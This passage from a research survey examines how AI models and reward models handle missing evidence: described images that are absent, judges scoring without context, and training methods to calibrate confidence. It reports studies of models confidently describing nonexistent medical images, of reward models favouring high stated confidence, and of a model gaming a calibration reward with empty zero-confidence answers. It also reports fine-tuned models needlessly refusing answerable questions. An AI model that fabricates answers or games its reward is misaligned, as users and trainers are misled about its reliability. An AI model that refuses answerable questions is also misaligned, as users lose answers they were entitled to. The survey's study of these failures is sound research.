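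Ahmed and colleagues found a similar effect of format in an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It answered despite blank or wrong images 44.7% of the time, and 89.9% of the time when instructed to answer directly. A test that uses a "reply with one letter" prompt may therefore measure compliance with the format as much as failure to notice that the image is missing or wrong.

OpenAI's December figures also suggest that a survey of ordinary use can't replace a missing-image test. Deception in real traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, while answers about missing images became more common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) checks for deception using conversations representative of ordinary use. It also reports that, in a separate test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 and is weaker when information may be missing.

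### Describing images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as a model's description of an absent image, given without expressing doubt. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models produced them 90–100% of the time.

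All three views count describing a missing image as a failure. Nothing in the input supports the description, there is no image it could match, and it could do harm, for instance if an upload fails without the user noticing. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose absent medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers.

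The views differ more on benchmark questions, whose text often contains clues. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 was right 76.0% of the time with images and about 48% without them. Under the success-based standard, its confidence could stay near 0.48, well above the 0.25 expected from blind guessing.

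A high success rate without images can be specific to the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision models, and radiologists by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in the questions and answers that wouldn't hold for real patients, so confidence trained to match its success rate on the benchmark would be far too high in a hospital.

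When the image was missing, GPT-5.1 was less accurate if the prompt said so and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had the image uses patterns that it doesn't use when asked to guess. The probability that a model answers correctly without the image therefore depends on whether the prompt says the image is missing, so researchers need to estimate it with the same prompt they used to measure the model's confidence.

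It is harder to tell whether a model uses an image that is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels some responses as mirage-like by comparing them with the model's responses to the same questions without the image. The label is only a proxy, because if the question strongly suggests the right answer and the image confirms it, a model could use the image and still give the same response without it.

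### Why training leaves the gap

Ahmed and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for answers that ignore the image. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. A model that makes the best possible use of the question but ignores the image has a higher training loss than one that also uses the image. The difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose that a yes/no question has the answer "yes" 90% of the time and that the image always settles it. The uncertainty without the image is 0.47 bits, so ignoring the image costs 0.47 bits per question. If the two answers were equally common, ignoring it would cost a full bit. The more predictable the answers are from the text, the less a model gains by learning to use the image.

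Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not directly affect how a model handles them. Fine-tuning on valid images can make a model much more likely to answer such questions. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on real images and correct answers, the rate at which it answered despite blank or wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

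### Training with real and blank images

One remedy is to contrast the real image with a blank one. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, leave the vision model unchanged and train a small network to estimate, from its internal state, whether its answer will be correct. During training, the network scores each question twice, once with the real image and once with a black one. For questions that the model answered correctly with the real image, it incurs a penalty

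max(0, γ − (confidence with real image − confidence with black image))

where γ is the smallest gap that avoids a penalty. If γ were 0.2, confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 would incur a penalty of 0.1. Two other terms in the loss reward accuracy and calibration on the real images.

This penalty builds in a version of the evidence-based view. Suppose a model would correctly say that a banana is yellow with or without the picture. The success-based standard would keep confidence almost the same, but the penalty pushes it down for the black image. In use, the network scores only the real image, so the penalty is meant to lower the network's confidence score when the model's internal state looks much as it would without a picture.

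Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. They tested it on new questions from the same collection and on six other sets, including medical images and financial charts. Across five vision models, its calibration error averaged 7.1% and its AUROC averaged 0.79, both better than for any of the seven methods they compared it with. These results suggest that the contrast with black images helps predict errors on intact ones, but they don't establish that confidence falls by the right amount when part of an image is hidden.

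Other methods change the model's stated confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* describes one by Du and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on pairs of original and noisy images after finding that its confidence barely changed when images were degraded. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidences for its perception and its reasoning, using a reward that ties the first to an estimate of the model's perceptual certainty.

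The VL-Calibration method lowers calibration error, but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* finds that the resulting confidence depends very little on the model's written description and reasoning. Masking up to three quarters of that text lowered confidence slightly, but masking all of it raised confidence. The image stayed visible throughout, so this doesn't show how the model would respond if the image were hidden.

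Ahmed and colleagues train the model to decline to answer instead of adjusting a confidence score. Their method, TIDE, pairs each question with its real image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trains the model to answer only with the real image. The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different parts of this set. The middle columns give the share of questions it answered as if the image supported an answer, and the last gives the share of real images on which it failed to answer.

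| Training images | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, different kind | Failed to answer, real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Real and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training with blank images alone taught the model to recognise blank images, but the model then answered from the wrong image much more often. It would still have scored perfectly on a test that only blanks the image. Adding wrong images to the training fixed most of the problem, but the model then declined more than a fifth of the questions it should have answered. The rates for blank and wrong images are probably somewhat too high, because human reviewers disagreed with many of the cases the automatic judge flagged.

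The full method first trains the connection between the image and language parts of the model to distinguish right images from wrong ones. It lowered the rate of unsupported answers in all ten models tested, from 45–88% to 3–18%, but unnecessary refusals varied widely. Two training runs of another model, InternVL3-8B, differed only in their random seed. One gave answers for 13.5% of blank or wrong images and declined to answer for 6.2% of real ones. The other gave answers for only 2.9% of blank or wrong images, but declined to answer for 44.3% of real ones.

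## What reward models and judges do when they cannot see what they need

To train a model to decline when its evidence is missing, developers need some way to tell justified answers from unjustified ones. They often use a reward model, or a judge, which is a language model instructed to grade a response or pick the better of two. Either may have to work without the document, question or camera view that would show whether an answer is justified. The dispute over whether an answering model's confidence should fall then applies to the reward model's or judge's scores too.

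### Reading a reward as a confidence

Developers train some reward models to predict whether a response is correct, and the score of such a model is already a confidence. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, define the ideal reward for a response y to a question x as

r(x, y) = P(y is correct | x)

A reward model trained on responses labelled right or wrong learns to estimate the probability that a response is right. Its average training loss is lowest when its score equals the true probability.

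Many other reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for a pair:

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Here m is the margin, the preferred response's score minus the other's. The function σ turns a margin into a probability of being preferred, so a margin of 2.0 gives 0.88 and a margin of 0 gives 0.5. Only the margin matters, so if an ablation lowers both scores by 4, from 5 and 3 to 1 and −1, the reward model's confidence in its preference stays at 0.88.

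Suppose two responses give different dates for the end of a contract, and the reward model can't see the contract. If both dates are equally plausible, the model should give each response a 0.5 probability of being the better one. If the margin between their scores stays at 2.0, it must come from something other than the contract, such as the tone of the responses.

The margin need not shrink to zero, because some flaws are visible without the evidence. If one response says that the contract ran for three years from March 2020 and ended in March 2022, a judge can reject it for bad arithmetic. The probability should move towards 0.5 only to the extent that the judge needed the hidden contract to tell the two responses apart. A third response that says the contract is missing should usually beat both.

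### Scoring a solution without the question

Xu and colleagues deleted different parts of the input to reward models for mathematics: the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything in the solution except the final answer. They measured how far the score moved in either direction. Deleting the question generally moved it least, and leaving only the final answer moved it most. The ranking of candidate solutions also changed less without the question than with half the steps missing.

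They then tested the effect on best-of-8 selection, in which an answering model writes eight solutions and the reward model picks one. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The two Skywork reward models chose among solutions from a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the Llama reward model among solutions from a weak 1-billion-parameter one.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama 8B |
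|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, single solution | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.2 | 66.7 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.0 | 65.8 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 66.2 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.2 | 64.3 | 32.6 |
| Wrong question and full solution | 65.2 | 64.4 | 24.0 |

For the smaller Skywork model, the result barely changed, from 66.2 with the question to 66.0 without it, but selection had added only 1.8 points, so there was little to lose. The Llama column is a better test because selection added 10.4 points there. Without the question it added 7.4, about three tenths less.

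Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent and make little use of the problem it is meant to solve. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that solutions tend to restate the question. A solution that starts "Tom has 3 boxes of 12 pencils, so he has 3 × 12 = 36" contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it. Deleting the question then removes little of the evidence, so the score could stay almost the same even under a strict rule that confidence must follow the evidence.

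In such a case, the reward model can no longer catch a misreading of the question. If the question had said 13 pencils, only someone who could see it would know that the solution was wrong. Suppose a solution has no visible error and scores 0.98, and 3% of such solutions misread the question. Its score should then fall to about 0.95 when the question is removed, so a small change may be right.

The results with the wrong question are also evidence that these reward models compare the solution with the question when both are present. A model that ignored the question would do no worse with the wrong one than with none, but the Llama model's selections fell to 24.0% with the wrong question, slightly worse than no selection. Replacing the numbers in a question with random ones changed scores even more than swapping whole questions, especially on GSM8K. These responses are reasonable, because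 a correct solution to one problem is usually wrong for another.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could delete both the question and every fact the solution repeats from it. Xu and colleagues never deleted both at once. They also report the size of the changes but not their direction, so we can't tell from the study whether the reward models became less confident when the question was gone.

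### Judging answers to retrieved documents

A judge may be able to check a mathematics solution from the solution alone, but usually needs outside information to check an answer about a legal case. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench to test judges on responses that depend on supplied documents. In some of its 2,000 response pairs, the documents contain the answer; in others, the better response is to decline. The best of the 18 models tested, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% consistent accuracy. Such measures usually require the judge to pick the better response in both orders, in which case random guessing would score about 25%.

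*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results on this benchmark for small open models. Most are ordinary language models, whose score for a response is the total log probability they assign to its tokens. For pairs in which one response answers and the other declines, the table shows how often each model scored the answer higher. The first figure should be high and the second low.

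| Model | Documents sufficient | Documents insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 74% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82% | 80% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 57% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 70% | 98% |
| Ministral-8B after training | 93% | 22% |

Before training, Ministral and Qwen preferred the answer about equally often whether or not the documents supported one. Skywork-Reward, a specialised reward model, preferred it more often when they didn't. Each figure comes from about 50 pairs, and the two columns use different questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. But a scorer that used the documents properly would have a gap as large as the one in the last row.

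The training for that row used ContextualJudgeBench pairs and a legal dataset that Franzone and colleagues built by evidence ablation. They started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a supporting passage. One version of each question came with the supporting passage and nine distractors, while the other came with ten distractors and no passages on the same topic. Four language models responded to each question using the passages, and another labelled the responses. When the supporting passage was missing, any response that declined to answer ranked above any that answered. This produced 1,220 pairs.

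The models that wrote the responses correctly declined to answer 95% of the time when the distractor passages were random, but only 74% of the time when a search engine had picked passages related to the question. A reward model that learned only from random passages might therefore learn to detect irrelevant text but fail to notice when related text lacks the answer.

Length was a more serious problem. When declining was right, the responses that declined averaged 12 tokens and those that answered averaged 104. At an average log probability of −0.5 per token, the totals would be −6 and −52, so the short response would score far higher whatever the documents contained. Franzone and colleagues scored the legal pairs by the average per token instead, but training on the original pairs still raised Ministral's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%, where chance is 50%. They then had a language model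 rewrite the short responses to match the others in length. Training on the rewritten legal pairs plus the ContextualJudgeBench pairs raised accuracy to 84.9%.

This gain needs careful interpretation because the test pairs were rewritten in the same way as the training pairs. Where answering was right, the rewriting replaced the short refusal with a made-up answer, so a bias toward refusals would not lower a reward model's score on those pairs. The last row of the table eases this concern, since the trained model still scored the answer higher in 93% of the ContextualJudgeBench pairs whose documents were sufficient.

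Ministral also improved somewhat on law that the training didn't cover. On yes/no questions about American housing statutes, the untrained model preferred "yes" almost every time, whatever the statute said. After training, it was right on 61% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 74% of those whose answer was "no". Franzone and colleagues did not test whether answering models trained on these scores would write better legal answers.

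Even a judge that sees the evidence may use it badly. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* had two Claude models judge the same answers for claims that the reference material did not support. The weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, found such claims at a rate of 0.25 in its own answers and 0.26 in Llama's, so the two models looked about equally faithful. The stronger judge found rates of 0.56 for Haiku and 0.41 for Llama.

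### What judges use in place of the missing context

A judge without the relevant context can still judge a response by its style. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied vague questions, for which the best response depends on facts about the user that the question leaves out. When evaluators received this context, they made fewer judgements based on surface features such as style. In some cases the context changed which of two models ranked higher.

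Losing context matters less when a judge can do without it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested language models that classify requests as safe or unsafe, with and without an explanation of the request. The explanation consistently helped on a set of novel prompts but had no significant effect on a more familiar set. Irrelevant text changed most judges' performance very little, so the benefit probably came from the explanation's content. For the familiar prompts, the judges may already have had the information they needed, much as a model can verify the Queen claim from memory.

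Stated confidence is another surface feature, and Leng and colleagues found that reward models give it a lot of weight. They attached made-up confidence ratings to about 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings were from 0 to 3.

Given two copies of a good response, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy 89 times. A good response may deserve high confidence, but ArmoRM also preferred the high-confidence copy of responses that people had rejected, by 2,598 to 374. It picked the better response in 92% of pairs without ratings, but in only 41% when the better response had a low confidence rating and the worse one had a high rating. Tulu-2-DPO, a language model that can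 also serve as a reward model, had a milder bias and preferred the high-confidence copy about 60% of the time.

Leng and colleagues added false confidence ratings rather than removing evidence, but the bias toward high ratings should do the most harm when a reward model can't check the answer. A judge who can't check a fact may reasonably trust a confident witness with a good record, but these ratings were random. Once training rewards high ratings, a model will also give them to its guesses, and the ratings will stop being informative.

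### Two ways to correct the bias

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. One of them, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence ratings on good responses and low ones on rejected responses. Before retraining, their Llama-based reward model preferred the high-confidence copy for 97% of good responses and 94% of rejected ones. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 38%.

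PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence rating, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If an answer scores 1 point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores 1 point below average, the signs reverse. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for answers that the reward model scores above average.

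But the formula doesn't reward intermediate confidence, because the adjustment is linear in confidence. If a model expects an answer to score even slightly above average, its best choice is a confidence of 1. The Brier score avoids this problem, because a model that is right 70% of the time gets its best expected score by giving a confidence of 0.7. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards applies that idea to training.

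The table gives results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that reasons step by step.

| Training | GSM8K: calibration error | GSM8K: AUROC | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | CommonsenseQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.257 | 0.52 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| PPO-M | 0.191 | 0.55 | 0.156 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 0.155 | 0.56 | 0.117 | 0.60 |

Both methods lowered calibration error. On GSM8K, part of the improvement came from a rise in accuracy of about three points. But stated confidence on GSM8K was still barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and on CommonsenseQA it became slightly worse at this. The methods mostly lowered confidence overall, so there is little reason to expect confidence to follow the evidence. A version for DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, did better. It cut a Mistral model's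 calibration error on GSM8K from 0.418 to 0.189 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data gave 0.346 and 0.60.

### Robot reward models with a blocked view

Reward models for robots estimate from video how far a task has advanced. The decisive object is often hidden from view, for example when an arm moves in front of it. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt. Annotators labelled the true state of the task separately from what each camera showed, so the researchers could change the evidence while keeping the events the same.

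Researchers compared good views with partial or useless views of the same moments, and scored how well each evaluator could tell whether the task had moved forward or backward. The reduced views lowered this score for 24 of 26 evaluators. None of the evaluators had any way to report that a view showed too little, which is a more important failing than the lower accuracy, since accuracy is expected to fall when the evidence is poor.

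Liang and colleagues tested seven general vision-language models on 22 videos in which the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. They gave the models pairs of consecutive images, taken one second apart, and asked whether the task was closer to completion in the later image. Six of the seven models reported progress on 55–99% of the pairs.

The prompt partly explains this, because it allowed only +1 or −1. The hidden task had advanced in 182 of the 194 pairs, so +1 was a sensible guess for anyone who knew that robots usually make progress. When the same models received the whole video and rated completion from 0 to 100 at each moment, they could leave the rating unchanged, and they reported a rise at no more than 7.2% of steps. Liang and colleagues count these flat ratings as errors but acknowledge that a flat rating is appropriate when the view is useless.

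A forced choice can also hide a change in confidence. One evaluator, Jev 1.14, gives probabilities for a fixed set of replies, but the benchmark records only the more probable reply. On image pairs with no evidence, Jev chose "rise" 96% of the time. The recorded replies would not show a fall in the probability of "rise" from 0.99 to 0.60.

A low score is also a poor substitute for admitting uncertainty. In one successful attempt, the wrist camera missed the moment when the robot put the object in place, and most evaluators scored the attempt much lower from that view than from the front camera. Someone reading the low score would think the robot had failed.

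More cameras can recover the missing evidence. Five evaluators built to take several views did better with a poor main view plus the other two cameras than with a good view alone. Some of this advantage may be an artefact of the single-view test, in which four of the five received the same picture in all three of their camera inputs.

### When the video lacks the context

A clear view of a robot doesn't always show how far it has got with its task. If it has to press a button eight times, the third press looks just like the seventh. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 videos of tasks like this and tested five robot reward models. When the models had only the overall instruction, their estimates of progress were off by 15.6 to 31.0 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When they had an instruction for the current step that included the relevant facts from earlier in the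 video, the error fell by 77–82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points.

Some of the models received the whole video but did not extract the information from it. This limits what an evidence ablation can reveal, because deleting the earlier frames might barely change the score of a model that wasn't using them, even though nobody could count the button presses without them.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers also placed each estimate within the correct step. The videos have 4.6 steps on average, so if the steps were equal in size, always guessing the midpoint of the current step would give an error of only about 5 points. When the models had to start each step from their own previous estimate, error fell by between 7% and 70%. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also had general vision-language models identify the current step and supply it, which cut one reward model's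 error by 63%.

### What these scores teach a model

Reinforcement learning usually trains the answering model to raise its expected score from the reward model, with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Ideal training multiplies the starting model's odds of one response over another by e^(m/β), where m is the first response's score minus the second's and β is the strength of the penalty. DPO relies on the same relationship.

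Suppose a model answers 90% of the time when it has the document and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and otherwise declines. The reward model's input doesn't show whether the document was there, and it scores answering 2.0 higher than declining. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of answering by 7.4 in both cases, so the model now answers 98.5% of the time with the document and 45% without it. With β = 0.5, it answers 86% of the time without the document.

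Training with the reward model has not made the answering model any better at distinguishing between having the document and not having it. The odds of answering were 81 times higher with the document than without it, both before and after training, but the model now gives many more unsupported answers. Before training, several of the scorers in the ContextualJudgeBench table came close to this behaviour even though they had the documents.

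Leng and colleagues' experiments contain a similar result for stated confidence. They trained the Llama model with an uncorrected reward model, with and without requests for a confidence rating in some of the prompts. They measured calibration error before and after training, using six sets of questions and two prompting styles for each. The error rose in 3 of the 12 comparisons without the requests and in 9 with them, when the reward model could reward high ratings. After training with the requests, error on questions from professional exams rose from 0.464 to 0.550 while accuracy stayed at about 43%. The same comparison with a Mistral model showed no such pattern, so the effect may depend on the reward model or the starting model.

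A flawed score does less harm when people use it only to choose among finished attempts than when they use it to train a robot. In Liang and colleagues' study, the robot reward model RoboReward was the worst of the specialised evaluators at detecting setbacks. Yet 93% of the attempts it ranked in the top tenth were complete successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. During training, the robot can learn to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores as success. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed reward model raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

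What the scorer sees also determines which standard the answering model learns. A scorer with the answer key will reward a lucky guess of Bogor after four clues, and over many questions this teaches the model to answer when its chance of being right is high enough. A scorer that sees only the four clues, and checks whether they rule out other cities, will penalise the same guess. Methods that train models to abstain often take the second approach, using labels for whether the input was sufficient.

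## Training confidence to follow the evidence

Developers can use an answer key to train a model's confidence as well as its answers. They can measure how often the model is right with a given set of evidence, then train its confidence towards that rate. SuffiCE, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this method to the same question with different pieces of evidence missing. It is the most direct attempt so far to train confidence in line with the success-based view.

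### How SuffiCE works

The researchers first build four to eight evidence states for each problem. For a medical case, every state includes the patient's history, and different states add different combinations of physical examination, imaging and other tests. For a MuSiQue question that depends on three Wikipedia paragraphs, the states range from the question alone to the question with all three paragraphs.

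The model then answers ten times from each state, and the training target is the share of correct answers, so four correct answers give a target of 0.4. A copy of the model receives the same state with the sufficiency probe described earlier. Its confidence c is the probability it assigns to "answer" when the only options are "answer" and "seek more information".

Training adjusts a small set of weights added to the copy so that c moves closer to the target. The model that writes the answers stays the same, so the targets stay the same too. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the target p and the confidence c:

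loss = −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c)

With a target of 0.4, a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 2.77 and a confidence of 0.51 gives 0.70. The lowest loss is 0.67, at a confidence of 0.4.

### Why the true probability gets the best score

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is another, and the reason is easier to see there. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports c, its expected Brier score is

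p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The choice of c doesn't affect p(1 − p), so the model gets the lowest expected score by setting c equal to p, which makes the first term zero. When p is 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 and reporting 0 gives 0.30.

Some penalties that look sensible don't favor honest reports. One example is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. If p is 0.3, an honest report of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.30. A model trained on this penalty would learn to report 0 whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right, and 1 otherwise.

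Cross-entropy also works with noisy targets. A state with a true success probability of 0.5 might get a target of 0.4 or 0.6 from ten answers, but these errors cancel on average, and the confidence that minimizes expected loss is still 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds its minimum by at least twice the mean squared error in confidence. Lowering the loss therefore limits both the error in average confidence and the error from changes that don't match the evidence. This guarantee applies only to the kinds of state included in the loss, so training has to include states with evidence missing.

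### Results on four models

Li and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a model from another family, Kimi K2.6. They used MedQA, MuSiQue and MIMIC. MIMIC is a set of real emergency admissions in which the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. SuffiCE had the best Brier score, AUROC and change correlation for every model on every dataset. It lowered Brier scores by 20–60% compared with the untrained confidence and raised AUROC by up to 0.16.

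The table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter model. Each cell lists the Brier score (lower is better), then the change correlation (higher is better).

| Confidence | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.124 / 0.25 | 0.268 / 0.37 | 0.197 / 0.36 |
| Rescaled | 0.110 / 0.25 | 0.134 / 0.51 | 0.099 / 0.39 |
| Trained on complete evidence only | 0.130 / 0.25 | 0.131 / 0.55 | 0.101 / 0.53 |
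| SuffiCE | 0.098 / 0.39 | 0.107 / 0.63 | 0.078 / 0.67 |

The rescaled row uses Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to make the untrained confidence better calibrated. The largest improvements, of about 60%, are on MedQA and MuSiQue, and rescaling alone achieves more than four fifths of each. Most of these improvements therefore come from correcting general overconfidence, which doesn't require the model to learn anything about evidence.

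But rescaling can't separate two states that started with the same confidence, even if only one of them contains the decisive paragraph. It leaves the order of the states unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. The correction also has to be fitted separately for each model, because with the same prompt, the 9-billion-parameter model was overconfident on all three datasets, while the 27-billion-parameter model and Kimi were underconfident on all three.

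Training on complete evidence teaches the model which problems are hard but gives it no examples with evidence missing. The version in the table had as many training steps as SuffiCE, so shorter training doesn't explain the difference between them. On MIMIC, its Brier score was slightly worse than with the untrained confidence. On MuSiQue, it did learn something useful about missing evidence, since its change correlation was much higher than with the rescaled confidence, though still lower than with SuffiCE.

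SuffiCE's errors are still large. A Brier score of 0.1 against success rates corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 in a single state, and sampling noise in the targets explains less than a thirteenth of the average score. SuffiCE's confidence is more useful for choosing which questions to answer. When the system answered only the 30% of MuSiQue questions on which its confidence was highest, 56.2% of its answers were right with SuffiCE, compared with 45.3% with the untrained confidence.

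### Recognising the decisive evidence

The clearest results come from MuSiQue's chain questions, in which each step needs the answer to the one before. One asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The first paragraph gives the religion (Islam), the second the convert (Ali), and the third the arbitrator (Abu Musa Ashaari).

With only the first two paragraphs of such chains, the model was right 6% of the time. Its confidence averaged 0.71 before training and 0.16 after. The untrained score rose with every supporting paragraph, so it behaved more like Keynes's weight of evidence than a probability of being right. The lower number is better here on all three views, because the text doesn't contain the answer and the model rarely knows it.

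To check that SuffiCE doesn't merely count useful paragraphs, Li and colleagues compared states that each had two of the three. Success was high only in states that included the last paragraph. The untrained confidence was similar in all these states, while SuffiCE's was low without the last paragraph and higher with it. On a strict evidence-based view, some of those higher scores are unjustified. Without the paragraph about Ali, the text doesn't establish that he was the first convert, so the model has to supply that link itself.

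The two views differ even more when all the evidence is present. One question is when the people who first brought slaves to New York reached the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. The three paragraphs establish that the Dutch navigator Abel Tasman sighted New Zealand on 13 December 1642. But the 9-billion-parameter model got this right only three times in ten, and SuffiCE gave a confidence of 0.34, compared with 0.96 before training. A confidence of 0.34 is almost perfect on the success-based view but far too low as a measure of how well the text supports the answer.

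The Hirschsprung case shows the method at work on a diagnosis. Every state in the table includes the patient's history.

| Evidence added to the history | Success rate | Untrained confidence | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

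Removing the biopsy from the fourth row lowers the success rate by 0.60. It lowers the untrained confidence by 0.01 and SuffiCE's by 0.46. A system that uses SuffiCE's confidence with a threshold of 0.8 would order the biopsy instead of naming a disease. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still answer from the X-ray, because SuffiCE's confidence is 0.51, which is too high for a model that is right 40% of the time.

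This case is easier than it looks because the decisive evidence includes the diagnosis. The biopsy report describes the missing nerve cells as "consistent with Hirschsprung's disease". A model could learn to raise its confidence when a test report contains the name of a disease, without judging what the findings mean. Reports that describe the findings but leave out the diagnosis would be a harder test.

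### What carries over to other models and datasets

A model can learn to predict another model's success. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on Kimi's success rates without showing them Kimi's answers. The largest Qwen model matched or beat a trained copy of Kimi on the Brier score for all three datasets, while the smallest did much worse. So SuffiCE doesn't depend on a model having special access to its own abilities. Much of what a model learns from it seems to be how to judge the problem and the evidence, which another capable model can also learn.

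Training helps less when the model is tested on a different dataset. The overall level of confidence did not transfer between the medical datasets, and the change correlation transferred only in part. Training on MIMIC raised the change correlation on MedQA from 0.37 to 0.40, while training on MedQA itself raised it to 0.63. Training on MedQA raised the correlation on MIMIC from 0.25 to 0.32, compared with 0.39 for training on MIMIC. The Brier score on MIMIC worsened from 0.124 to 0.167 because the model trained on the harder MedQA cases was underconfident.

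The test sets are also small, with 60 MIMIC admissions, 63 MedQA cases and 80 MuSiQue questions. Each contains 302 to 600 evidence states, but states from the same problem are not independent. For the smallest model on MIMIC, the change correlation averaged 0.46 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

The researchers built all the states in advance, so nobody has yet tested SuffiCE while a model gathers evidence for itself. The difference could matter because a missing test in an ordinary medical file is itself a clue about the patient. A model trained on records in which researchers deliberately hid tests may learn to ignore that clue.

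### Rewarding calibrated confidence

SuffiCE leaves the answers alone. Reinforcement learning can train the answers and the stated confidence together. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from it:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. A model that reports its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of p². It therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true chance that it is.

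Both parts of the formula are necessary. If the reward were the negative Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues tried this, their model soon gave only empty or trivial answers at zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the full reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. On questions with all their supporting paragraphs, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone, and its accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). The improvement was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error was 0.23 instead of 0.36. It was also smaller for Qwen2.5-7B on six datasets it wasn't trained on, where the error averaged 0.21 instead of 0.46. On SimpleQA, where Qwen2.5-7B was right only 12%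 of the time, its error was 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this kind of reward by also asking the model for its confidence in its reasoning.

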